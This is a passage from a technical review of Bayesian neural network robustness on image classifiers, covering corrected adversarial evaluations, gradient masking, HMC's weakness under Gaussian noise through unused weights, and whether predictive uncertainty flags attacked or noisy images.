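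Another problem is limited numerical precision. The networks that Feng and colleagues trained with this code often produced very large logits. If the correct class's logit is 110 higher than every other, softmax gives each wrong class a probability of about $10^{-48}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can store is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient also becomes exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, and the tester counts the image as having withstood it. Feng and colleagues found zero gradients for a large fraction of the images.

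They fixed this by dividing the logits by 100 while computing the attack. A lead of 110 becomes 1.1, softmax gives the correct class a probability of about 0.25, and the gradient is usable again. They tested the resulting images on the unscaled network, so any errors they found are errors the network itself makes.

Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) had met the same problem earlier, in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained variational networks based on the design of Carbone and colleagues. These networks were often so confident that the probability of the correct class reached 1 and the team could not compute gradients. They switched to a loss based on the difference between logits, which does not flatten out when the network is this confident.

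Ordinary networks can have the same fault. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) finds that software rounding causes zero gradients in two standard CNNs trained on voting data, and it also overcomes them with a loss on the logits. So this kind of gradient masking does not come from Bayesian inference itself, and it can make whichever network has the larger logits look more robust.

### The corrected attacks on earlier networks

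Feng and colleagues compare the MNIST accuracies that Carbone and colleagues reported in 2020 with their own results after the corrections. All values are percentages.

| Network | Result | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Reported in 2020 | – | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| HMC | Re-evaluated | 95.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| BBB | Reported in 2020 | – | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| BBB | Re-evaluated | 97.4 | 51.5 | 0.07 |

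The BBB network kept about half its accuracy under FGSM but almost none under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have made it look moderately robust.

However, the re-evaluation changed the attack settings as well as correcting the errors. Carbone and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 and 15 steps of PGD. The re-evaluation used 40 steps, and its appendix gives the radius as 0.3. Some of the drop must come from the larger radius, and the table does not show how much accuracy would remain under a corrected attack at 0.1. Even so, the random-sign control had already shown that the reported 97% for HMC was too high for a radius of 0.1.

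Feng and colleagues make the same criticism of the 2022 paper by Bortolussi and colleagues, but they report new figures only for the 2020 results. They also reprint faulty lines from one code repository, while the journal version of the 2022 paper links to a different one. The 86% that the 2022 HMC network kept under PGD at 0.1 is therefore doubtful, but no one appears to have published a direct re-test.

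They agree that the analysis of the infinite limit is correct, but say it does not seem to explain what the experiments had appeared to show.

The other re-evaluation tested a BNN with an added penalty intended to make it robust, which Zhang, Hua and colleagues proposed in 2021. Their attack code computed the gradient on a single randomly chosen network, applied softmax twice, and gave PGD an enormous step size. Feng and colleagues reprint the code with a step size of 100,000, though they give it as 10,000 in their text. With either step size, PGD can only jump between the edges of the allowed range. Feng and colleagues instead averaged the predictions of 20 sampled networks and set the step to a tenth of the radius.

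At a radius of 0.3, these corrections lowered accuracy on MNIST from 25.3% to 8.6% under FGSM and from 3.6% to 0.04% under PGD. At 0.16, where Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit, accuracy fell from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM and from an already low 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD. (The results table labels the corrected run as 0.10, but the appendix says 0.16.) The network, which was fully connected, is therefore not robust. The penalty may still help slightly, but Feng and colleagues do not list results for the same network without it.

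### Four kinds of inference under the same attack

Correcting other people's code can show that a reported result was wrong, but a better-trained BNN might still be robust. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own networks with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, BBB and FSVI. They used a four-layer CNN and the 18-layer residual network ResNet-18 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 40 steps, at each step drawing ten sets of weights and following the gradient of their averaged prediction. For the final predictions, they averaged over 100 sets of weights.

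The table gives robust accuracy in percent at the usual radii of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255. The MNIST and FashionMNIST results are for the four-layer CNN, and the CIFAR-10 results are for ResNet-18.

| Inference | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion, FGSM | Fashion, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 37.2 | 1.1 | 34.7 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| HMC | 21.4 | 0.6 | 32.8 | 6.7 | – | – |
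| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| BBB | 2.6 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| FSVI | 41.9 | 0.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

Under PGD, every network did worse than random guessing, which would get 10% right. The deterministic CNN was slightly more accurate than any of the Bayesian networks on both MNIST and FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the four results were within about one point of each other. Accuracies on clean images were also close.

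The FGSM results lack this consistency. On CIFAR-10, all three BNNs beat the deterministic network, with FSVI ahead by 20 points. On FashionMNIST, the deterministic network beat all four BNNs. FSVI came first on MNIST with the four-layer CNN, but kept only 6.5% accuracy with ResNet-18. A team that tested only FGSM on CIFAR-10 could have reported a large Bayesian advantage that 40 steps of PGD on the same networks would have removed.

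Researchers have nevertheless continued to evaluate BNNs with FGSM. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) proposes a way to train BNNs with roughly the computing resources needed for a single network, and uses FGSM to evaluate their robustness on CIFAR-10. The reported differences between methods may be real, but FGSM cannot establish whether they are.

The benchmark could also miss a small robustness advantage. Feng and colleagues chose the usual radii partly because standard models fail completely there, and at those radii a BNN that was somewhat more robust than a CNN could end up with the same accuracy of a few percent. The results do rule out accuracies like the 97% reported in 2020.

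The team repeated the attacks at smaller radii while varying the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Robust accuracy at these radii depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed, and the BNNs had no marked advantage. Comparing one BNN with one CNN at a small radius is therefore weak evidence, because a different learning rate might reverse the result. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that compares a CNN with a BNN and an ensemble, used FGSM on MNIST only up to a radius of 0.05, a sixth of the usual limit. The thesis also includes PGD tests, but ranking models at such small radii requires repeated training runs with several settings.

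In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Arno Blaas had reported a similar negative result. He found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and a deterministic one on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Feng and colleagues describe his work as the first evidence against robust BNNs. Because his result came from a different researcher and used HMC, the finding does not depend on one team's code or on a crude approximation of the posterior.

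### Attacking weights that change with every prediction

Ten samples per step may seem too few to attack a BNN properly. The attacker computes the gradient on one set of sampled networks, but the model then predicts with a different set. Däubener and Fischer analysed how much this mismatch hinders the attacker.

For linear scores, let $\Delta$ be the lead of the correct class over a rival, $g$ the gradient of that lead, and $\alpha$ the angle between the attack direction and the most direct route to the boundary between the two classes. All three quantities belong to the networks used for the prediction. If $\alpha$ is below 90 degrees, an attack of Euclidean length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ fails to make the rival win when

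$$\frac{\Delta}{\lVert g\rVert\cos\alpha} > \lVert\delta\rVert.$$

If the attack direction is 60 degrees off the direct route, the attacker has to move the image twice as far, and at 90 degrees or more no distance is enough. Drawing more samples for the attack makes its direction less random and so reduces the angle, but the angle never reaches zero because the model draws new weights when it predicts. Some of the attacker's handicap would therefore remain after all the coding errors were fixed.

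Däubener and Fischer tested this with a fully connected variational network on FashionMNIST and residual CNNs with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10. Their attacks took one gradient step and limited the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, so the accuracies can't be compared with those in the benchmark. The attacks lowered accuracy more as the number of samples used to compute them rose from 1 to 100.

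The number of weight samples used for prediction hardly affected accuracy under attack. The variational network kept 35.8% accuracy when it predicted with one set of weights and 36.5% when it averaged 100. One of the dropout networks kept 42.6% with one set and 42.8% with 100. Averaging more networks brings the model's gradient closer to its expected direction, which helps the attacker, but it also shortens the gradient, which hinders the attacker by the same amount on average. The protection in these tests therefore came from the attacker not knowing which weights the model would draw.

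PGD reduces this uncertainty as it runs, because it draws new weights at every step. Feng and colleagues drew ten samples in each of 40 steps, or 400 per image. Däubener and Fischer note that attacks with many steps may need only a few samples per step. If ten were too few, the BNNs would look more robust than they are, but none in the benchmark table kept more than 6.7% accuracy under PGD.

Däubener and colleagues had tried to attack a BNN without sampling its weights. They set each weight of a variational CNN to its posterior mean, attacked the resulting deterministic network, and tested the adversarial images on the BNN. With FGSM, this was about as effective as averaging the gradients of five sampled networks on MNIST or seven on FashionMNIST. Attacking a batch of MNIST images took 88 milliseconds, compared with 366 for the five-sample attack.

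Attacking the mean network worked less well with PGD, whose many steps fitted the changes too closely to that network for them to transfer well to the BNN. PGD computed on the BNN itself, with several samples per step, was the strongest attack in the study. Pang and colleagues found the same pattern. The mean network is useful as a quick check or a starting point. Feng and colleagues used it as a starting point against a dropout network that classifies photographs of cats and dogs, where PGD's gradients had begun to fade. They attacked the network with dropout switched off, continued from those images with dropout on, and reduced accuracy to 2%.

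### How far the negative results reach

Feng and colleagues did not tune their attacks or run AutoAttack, but doing either could only have lowered the accuracies further. Their choice of networks limits the results more seriously.

HMC is the most important case, but the team could run it only on a small CNN, and the description of that network is inconsistent. The appendix describes training on 10,000 MNIST images and reports about 96% accuracy on clean images, while the benchmark table gives 99.26%. The re-evaluated HMC network reached 95.9%, so the appendix may be describing that experiment. According to the discussion, the HMC network has 100,000 parameters, but the four-layer CNN described in the appendix would have at least 430,000.

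These discrepancies make the HMC results harder to reproduce, but they do not support the claim of robustness. The network with 96% clean accuracy fell to 2.2% under PGD, and the one with 99% fell to 0.6%. A stronger objection is that HMC may not have come close to the exact posterior for either network. The appendix describes 20 integration steps per sample, very few by the standards of Izmailov and colleagues. The results show that HMC, run with the compute researchers usually have, does not make a small CNN robust. How the exact posterior of a large network would behave cannot be determined from these results, and Feng and colleagues leave that question open.

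The re-evaluations also cover only papers with public code. Pang and colleagues and Uchendu and colleagues had released none, so Feng and colleagues could not check their attacks. The benchmark is still evidence against both papers, since BBB and similar variational methods were among the methods that failed. It is weaker evidence about the practical situation that Pang and colleagues in effect tested, where the attacker has no access to the BNN. Feng and colleagues leave such transfer attacks to future work.

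The benchmark also does not include moment propagation, whose training objective differs from those of the four methods tested. Their failure therefore does not prove that eVI or exVDP would fail.

### Advice for testers, and the response since 2024

Based on the errors they found, Feng and colleagues advise testers to attack the loss of the averaged prediction and to check that the software applies softmax only once. They also advise freezing the normalisation layers but leaving dropout and other random components on. In training mode, the normalisation layers make the prediction for one image depend on the other images in its batch. Common software libraries switch both kinds of component with one setting, so testers need to set them separately.

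Testers should monitor the gradients throughout the attack, since gradients should never vanish while the attack targets accuracy. They should also enlarge the radius to see whether the model ever fails, and check for masked gradients. If the model still withstands the attack, they can attack fixed networks drawn from the posterior, and if PGD fails, they can try AutoAttack. If a system rejects images based on its uncertainty, the attack should target the uncertainty as well.

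Bortolussi and colleagues, who proved the cancellation result, have not withdrawn their empirical claims. The journal version of their paper, dated April 2025, still concludes that BNNs are more robust than deterministic networks to both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. The journal accepted it in March 2024, before the re-tests appeared, so it is not a reply to them. The gradient-free result does not rule out the rounding problem, because the attack used, ZOO, estimates a slope of zero whenever the probabilities round to the same values before and after a small change to the image.

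There appears to be no published rebuttal of the corrected attacks, and related work from 2025 treats BNNs as vulnerable. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) finds that an attacker can manipulate the uncertainty of a variational BNN by making small changes to MNIST images. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains variational BNNs to resist adversarial attacks, then tests them with 50-step PGD and with an attack that Feng and colleagues designed to lower both accuracy and uncertainty.

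## What random noise does to a Bayesian average

Gradient masking cannot distort results on random noise, so the corrected attacks do not affect this evidence. Comparisons under noise are simpler than those under adversarial attack, but they have not consistently favoured Bayesian inference. In the most careful experiments, networks sampled with HMC did better than ordinary networks on clean images but worse on noisy ones, and cruder approximations to Bayesian inference did better than HMC on the noisy images.

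### The corruption benchmarks

Much of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies standard corruptions to CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and keeps the original labels. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) lists 19 types in four families: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital changes (such as JPEG compression). Each type has five severity levels, which are ranks, not standard deviations. Many studies use only 15, 16 or 18 types, so their averages are not strictly comparable.

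MNIST-C is the equivalent for handwritten digits. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) lists its 15 corruption types, including shot noise, impulse noise, rotation, fog and added zigzag lines. Plain Gaussian noise is not one of them, so researchers who want it on MNIST add it themselves and choose the level.

*ConwayNet* (2026) gives formulas for three of the noise types, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1:

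- Gaussian noise takes its usual form, except that the tester clips each noisy pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
- Shot noise imitates a sensor that counts too few photons. It replaces a pixel $x$ with $k/c$, where $k$ is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean $cx$. A smaller $c$ means stronger noise.
- Impulse noise turns a fraction $c$ of the pixels fully black or fully white, with equal probability.

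These types of noise affect black pixels differently, which matters for MNIST. Shot noise leaves a black pixel black, because a count with mean zero is always zero. Impulse noise turns some black pixels white. Clipped Gaussian noise brightens about half of the black pixels and leaves the rest unchanged, so it raises the average brightness of a dark image.

### Accuracy and calibration as the corruption grows

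Accuracy is only one way to judge a classifier on corrupted images. A network that loses accuracy but also lowers its confidence is more useful than one that stays confident, and calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy. The usual figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the $N$ test images into bins by the probability of the predicted class, then compares the average confidence in each bin $B_s$ with the share of correct predictions:

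$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\big|.$$

If 60% of the images fall in a bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, and the other 40% in a bin with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.55, the ECE is $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.05 = 0.14$. A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. For example, a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every image has an ECE of zero on a test set with ten equally common classes.

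Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured accuracy and ECE for 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, using 16 corruption types at all five severities. They compared a standard network against Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, Bayesian treatments of the last layer only, and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides a standard network's logits by a constant chosen on clean images.

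Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew. Ensembles remained the most accurate. The methods had similarly low ECE under slight corruption, but ensembles were clearly the best calibrated under strong corruption. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly corrupted images, but its ECE rose sharply as the corruption increased, so good calibration on clean data does not guarantee good calibration on noisy data.

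Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble did better simply because it had ten times as many weights. They doubled the number of filters in the standard and dropout networks, which brought no improvement under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks already gave most of the benefit. Averaging over separately trained networks therefore seems to help, but each network is a deterministic CNN. The summary also pools noise with blur, fog and other corruptions, so it gives no separate ranking for Gaussian noise.

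Their most favourable result for variational inference comes from MNIST. The variational network was the least accurate on clean digits but had by far the best Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) under strong shifts. These shifts were rotations and sideways movements, so the result does not measure resistance to noise.

A calibration advantage can also depend on when training stops. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) compares Bayesian and ordinary networks on blurred digits from the USPS data set. The Bayesian networks had a lower ECE during the first 20 epochs, after which the ordinary ones caught up. The experiment used blur instead of random noise, and each digit class had its own range of blur, so the amount of blur was a clue to the class.

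### HMC on clean and corrupted images

None of the methods that Ovadia and colleagues tested closely approximates the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same kind of test with their large HMC computation. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their 20-layer residual network, with CIFAR-10-C results averaged over 16 corruptions and all severities. SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) adds random noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights keep moving around the posterior instead of settling at one point.

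| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 18.7 |
| Single deterministic network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 12.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 11.5 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 11.1 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 10.5 |

HMC started six points ahead of the single network and ended level with it. At high severities the single network was ahead, even though HMC averaged hundreds of sampled networks. Noise was among the corruptions that hurt HMC most. HMC was better calibrated than the single network on some corruptions and worse calibrated on others.

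Izmailov and colleagues suggest that improvements from Bayesian methods on corrupted data may be a sign of a poor approximation to the posterior. Two methods that are related to SGLD but more elaborate partly fit this suggestion. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 76.4% and 73.4%, lower than SGLD's, and their predictions on the corrupted images agreed with HMC's more often. On clean images, however, the method with 73.4% accuracy agreed with HMC slightly less often than SGLD did.

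The deterministic baseline is weaker than one a practitioner would use. The team trained every method without data augmentation (randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the training images) because augmentation has no clean interpretation as a likelihood. A standard network with augmentation would probably score well above 83%. This makes HMC's failure to beat even the weaker baseline on corrupted images more striking.

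They reproduced the effect with Gaussian noise alone, on MNIST, using a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units. HMC and ordinary training were about equally accurate on clean digits, but HMC's accuracy fell much faster as the noise grew. At a standard deviation of 3, the deterministic network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single HMC sample only about 20%. (The figure of 3 probably refers to pixels divided by their spread in the training set. On the 0-to-1 scale it would be about 0.9, which is very strong noise.)

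HMC did about as well as ordinary training when the team sharpened the posterior by raising its density to the power $1/T$, with $T = 0.001$. This is called a cold posterior, and its temperature $T$ is unrelated to temperature scaling of the logits. The team's explanation for HMC's weaker performance without sharpening was that each HMC sample fits the data less well than a trained network does. Averaging the samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones.

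### Weights that the training images never test

Two of the four researchers then joined new co-authors and found a more specific cause. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, start from the pixels near the edge of an MNIST image, many of which are black in every training image. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If pixel $k$ is always zero, its weight $w_k$ affects no training prediction, and the likelihood does not depend on it. When the prior treats the weights as independent, Bayes' rule gives

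$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; \big[\,p(\mathcal{D}\mid w_{-k})\,p(w_{-k})\,\big]\;p(w_k),$$

where $w_{-k}$ stands for all the other weights. The posterior for $w_k$ is therefore just its prior, and every sampled network has a different random weight at that pixel. Regularised training leads to a different value. Weight decay keeps shrinking $w_k$, no training image pulls it back, and it ends at zero.

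On clean test images the random weights do no harm, because they multiply zeros. Noise changes that. Suppose there are 50 such pixels, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. Each pixel adds the product of a random weight and a random brightness, with variance $0.1^2\times0.3^2 = 0.0009$. Together the 50 pixels add a random term to the hidden unit, with standard deviation

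$$\sqrt{50\times0.0009} \approx 0.21.$$

In the regularised network these pixels add nothing. Clipping the noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1, as in the *ConwayNet* formula, leaves half of them black and reduces the figure to 0.15. The effect was much larger in the MNIST experiments of Izmailov and colleagues. Their Gaussian prior also had a standard deviation of 0.1, but the noise on their rescaled pixels had a standard deviation of 3, so 50 unused pixels would add a term of about 2.1.

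Averaging over many sampled networks does not remove the damage. In a linear model, the random term would cancel because it is as often positive as negative. Izmailov and colleagues show that Bayesian linear regression makes the same average prediction as its single best setting of the weights. But a ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so if a hidden unit would otherwise receive exactly zero, a random term of size 0.21 raises its average output to about 0.085. Under impulse noise on MNIST, the accuracy of their HMC network rose from 85.3% with 10 samples to 90.7% with 100, but only to 91.3% with 1,200.

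The theory of cancelling gradients relies on the same undetermined responses. These responses may cancel in the gradient at a training image, but noise moves the image a finite distance, and they do not cancel over that distance. This fits Gal and Smith's finding that random noise changed their HMC network's answer far more often than their deterministic network's.

### From black pixels to any fixed pattern

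A tester could delete the black pixels, but the same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the pixels is constant in the training data, and that is harder to avoid. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, their difference is always zero, and the data determine only the sum of their two weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution, as the weight of a single black pixel does.

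Convolutional layers apply each small filter everywhere in the image, so a black border does not leave any filter weight unused. For a CNN, the relevant patterns are those that hold inside every patch the filter covers. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so fine checkerboard-like patterns vary very little within these patches, and the filter weights for those patterns stay close to the prior. Gaussian noise adds the same variance in every direction, including along these patterns. Moving a digit sideways produces no new kinds of patch, and the Bayesian CNN of Izmailov and colleagues withstood such shifts well.

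They tested the explanation on MNIST by adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most, or only along the 50 in which they vary least. Noise along the high-variance directions affected the HMC network and the deterministic one about equally. Noise along the low-variance directions hardly affected the deterministic network but sharply lowered the HMC network's accuracy. This is the strongest evidence for the mechanism, since only the direction of the noise changes.

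A test with small training sets and no added noise also supports this explanation. When there are few training images, many more directions are constant by chance. After training on 50 MNIST images, HMC classified 53.4% of test digits correctly, compared with 66.4% for the deterministic network. With 1,000 training images, both classified about 90% correctly.

The mechanism also explains why cold posteriors do well under noise. Raising a Gaussian prior to the power $1/T$ multiplies its variance by $T$. With $T = 0.001$, the standard deviation of an unused weight falls from 0.1 to about 0.003, which is nearly as good as zero. But sharpening also shrinks the rest of the posterior. In the follow-up experiments, it helped with some kinds of noise, but on MNIST it hurt performance under brightness changes and stripes and brought no significant gain on average.

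Deterministic training can in principle have the same problem, because without weight decay an unused weight stays at its random starting value. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained this way still did well on most corruptions if the starting values were small, and that larger starting values generally made them less robust.

### Priors that shrink the unused weights

If the prior causes the problem, a better prior should reduce it. Izmailov and colleagues propose one they call EmpCov, for the first layer only:

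$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training pixels (or, for a CNN, of the patches), $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. In a direction where the training images have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the weights have prior variance $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\epsilon$. In a direction where the images never vary, the prior variance is just $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the random term in the 50-pixel example would shrink from 0.21 to 0.021. The prior depends on the training images but not on their labels, and the team argues that this keeps it valid.

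It improved the fully connected HMC network on MNIST and the HMC CNN on CIFAR-10 under most corruptions, especially noise, and made both competitive with deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10-C, it was the only version that consistently matched the ensembles' calibration. With the standard Gaussian prior, calibration was better on average than a single network's but worse for impulse noise at the highest severity.

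On MNIST, EmpCov raised the CNN's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%, but did little for fog or brightness changes, which raise the value of nearly every pixel. If every pixel rises by $c$, a filter's output shifts by $c$ times the sum of its weights, which can push a ReLU to zero across the whole image. A second prior, SumFilter, keeps that sum close to zero. It greatly improved accuracy under fog and brightness changes but not under Gaussian noise.

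Izmailov and colleagues tried three families of heavier-tailed priors, and all did badly under Gaussian noise. EmpCov can also hurt performance, because it favours whatever varies most in the training images. When the researchers made ten pixels reveal the class during training but not at test time, the fully connected HMC network scored 87.0% with EmpCov and 90.8% with the ordinary Gaussian prior.

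### Which approximations share the problem

Variational inference with an unrestricted Gaussian is fully subject to this effect, because the Gaussian can match the prior in every weight direction that the training data leaves unused. Bayes-by-Backprop uses an independent Gaussian for each weight and is only partly subject to it. If a pixel is always black in the training data, the likelihood term does not depend on that pixel's weight, so the KL term pulls the weight's distribution all the way back to the prior. But if an unused direction involves several pixels, independent Gaussians cannot be wide along it without also being wide in directions that the data constrains.

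The two equal pixels show how much this helps. Suppose the data fix the sum of the two weights (divided by $\sqrt2$) to within a standard deviation of 0.01, while the standard deviation of their difference (also divided by $\sqrt2$) stays at its prior value of 0.1. The best pair of independent Gaussians has a precision, or inverse variance, equal to the average of the two precisions, $(10{,}000+100)/2 = 5{,}050$, so its standard deviation is about 0.014 in every direction. The approximation badly understates the uncertainty about the difference, and this error makes the network about seven times less sensitive to noise in that direction.

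Izmailov and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST using the fully connected network. The deterministic network used weight decay, and the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 3 on the rescaled pixels. All values are percentages.

| Corruption | Deterministic | Bayes-by-Backprop | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
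| Scaling | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

Under Gaussian noise, Bayes-by-Backprop falls between the other two, as the theory predicts. The theory does not explain its lead over the deterministic network under brightness changes and stripes.

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is trained with regularisation. Similarly, Monte Carlo dropout avoids it because it switches units on and off in a single trained network whose unused weights are already near zero. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in ordinary training, so it also keeps the effect of weight decay.

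SGLD was the most robust method on CIFAR-10-C, which is harder to explain. It also aims to sample from the posterior, so its unused weights should vary as widely as they do under the prior. Either its samples had not spread that far in the unused directions, or unused weights only partly explain why HMC did worse on photographs.

### Reconciling this with the gains of small variational networks

The Rowan group reported that Bayes-by-Backprop and eVI tolerated Gaussian noise better than a deterministic CNN did, by 7 and 15 points at a variance of 0.1 on MNIST. Those figures are consistent with the unused-weight mechanism. eVI predicts the class from mean weights, so the random part that damages an HMC network never enters the prediction, and the mean of an unused weight goes to zero as it does under weight decay. Bayes-by-Backprop does sample its weights, but the first layer of a CNN has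 no weights tied to black border pixels.

The mechanism does not explain why those networks *beat* a deterministic one. The most likely reason is still the weak baseline, which trained for only four epochs. The deterministic network in the last table trained for 100 epochs with weight decay and beat Bayes-by-Backprop by eight points under Gaussian noise. Its architecture and noise level were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

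On CIFAR-10-C, variational inference beat a single network by more than four points, but it was already three points ahead on clean images. Only about one point of that lead comes from extra resistance to corruption, and a deep ensemble gained about as much. Pang and colleagues found a larger advantage under speckle noise on traffic signs. That result does not contradict the mechanism either, because speckle leaves black pixels black and so would not activate unused ones.

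Another way to avoid random first-layer weights is to make only the classifier Bayesian. Javed, Mihaylova and Bouaynaya (2022), in *Robustness analysis of Gaussian process convolutional neural network with uncertainty quantification*, place a Gaussian process on top of an ordinary two-layer CNN and report more reliable results than Monte Carlo dropout on noisy and blurred images. They also train their network to give the right labels when similar images replace the originals, which could make any network more tolerant of noise, so the gain may not come from the Gaussian process.

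### Recent results under Gaussian noise

*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses only the Gaussian noise from CIFAR-10-C, at severities 1, 3 and 5. Its method, which randomly switches between activation functions, had the best Brier score under mild noise. Monte Carlo dropout was slightly more accurate than the alternatives at severities 3 and 5. The suggested reason is that dropout trains a network to work with some of its features missing, a regularisation effect that doesn't require a posterior.

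Differences between architectures can be far larger than any of the gaps between inference methods. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a corruption benchmark for handwritten Tamil characters, compares standard deterministic networks under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30, or about 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale if the original pixels run from 0 to 255. ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, scored 97.8% with and without the noise. EfficientNet fell from 97.8% to 84.7% and RegNet from 97.7% to 68.4%, while MnasNet, a compact network designed for phones, scored only 0.7% under noise. Any comparison of Bayesian and deterministic networks under noise therefore has to use the same architecture for both, even if the two networks are equally accurate on clean images.

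## Whether predictive uncertainty gives warning of noise and attacks

A BNN that misclassifies disturbed images could still be safe to use if its uncertainty rose on the images it gets wrong. The user could set an uncertainty limit and pass every image above it to a person. Early studies found that uncertainty rises under both Gaussian noise and adversarial attacks, but most of those attacks took a single step. Stronger attacks often leave a BNN more certain of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

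### Two sources of uncertainty

The total uncertainty of a BNN is the entropy of its averaged probabilities $\bar p$:

$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c.$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. With $M$ sampled networks that give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H[\bar p] = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] + I.$$

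The first part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. It measures data (aleatoric) uncertainty, such as the ambiguity of a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. The second part, $I$, measures epistemic uncertainty. It is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much we would learn about the right weights from the true label. It is zero when all the sampled networks give the same probabilities.

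Suppose two sampled networks classify an ambiguous digit, and both give "1" and "7" a probability of 0.5 each. The total entropy is 0.693, and all of it is data uncertainty. For a second image, one network gives "1" a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. The average probability is still 0.5 and the total entropy still 0.693, but each network's own entropy is only 0.056. The remaining 0.637 is epistemic uncertainty. For a deterministic CNN, the epistemic part is always zero, so its entropy cannot distinguish these two cases.

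Some studies use the variance of the sampled probabilities, summed over the classes. Smith and Gal (2018) show in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that this variance is the first term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the example, the summed variance is zero for the first image and 0.48 for the second.

### Scoring a classifier that can refuse

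Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the images that remain after the classifier refuses the most uncertain ones. If a network classifies five clean images correctly and five attacked images incorrectly, its accuracy without refusals is 50%. Refusing two of the attacked images raises it to 62.5% (five of eight), while refusing two of the clean ones lowers it to 37.5% (three of eight).

Feng and colleagues average the selective accuracy over refusal rates from 0% to 99%. On a test set that is half clean and half attacked, they put random refusal at 50, the best possible score at 87.5 and the worst at 12.5. The last two figures assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the refusal rate $r$ grows. It follows a curve instead. A perfect detector has an accuracy of $0.5/(1-r)$ until it has refused all the attacked images, which gives an average of

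$$0.5\ln 2 + 0.5 \approx 0.847.$$

The correct limits are therefore about 84.7 and 15.3, so a score of 15 already means complete failure.

Other studies use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen unattacked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Rising uncertainty under noise and single-step attacks

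Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested whether a richer approximate posterior gives better warning. Their method multiplies the weights by random factors whose distribution can have several peaks, so the posterior can too. They attacked small CNNs with FGSM. On MNIST, their network's accuracy fell very quickly to near chance, but its entropy rose nearly to the maximum, so a system with an entropy limit would have rejected most of those images. Monte Carlo dropout kept more accuracy but gave its predicted class an average probability above 0.7 even on attacked images.

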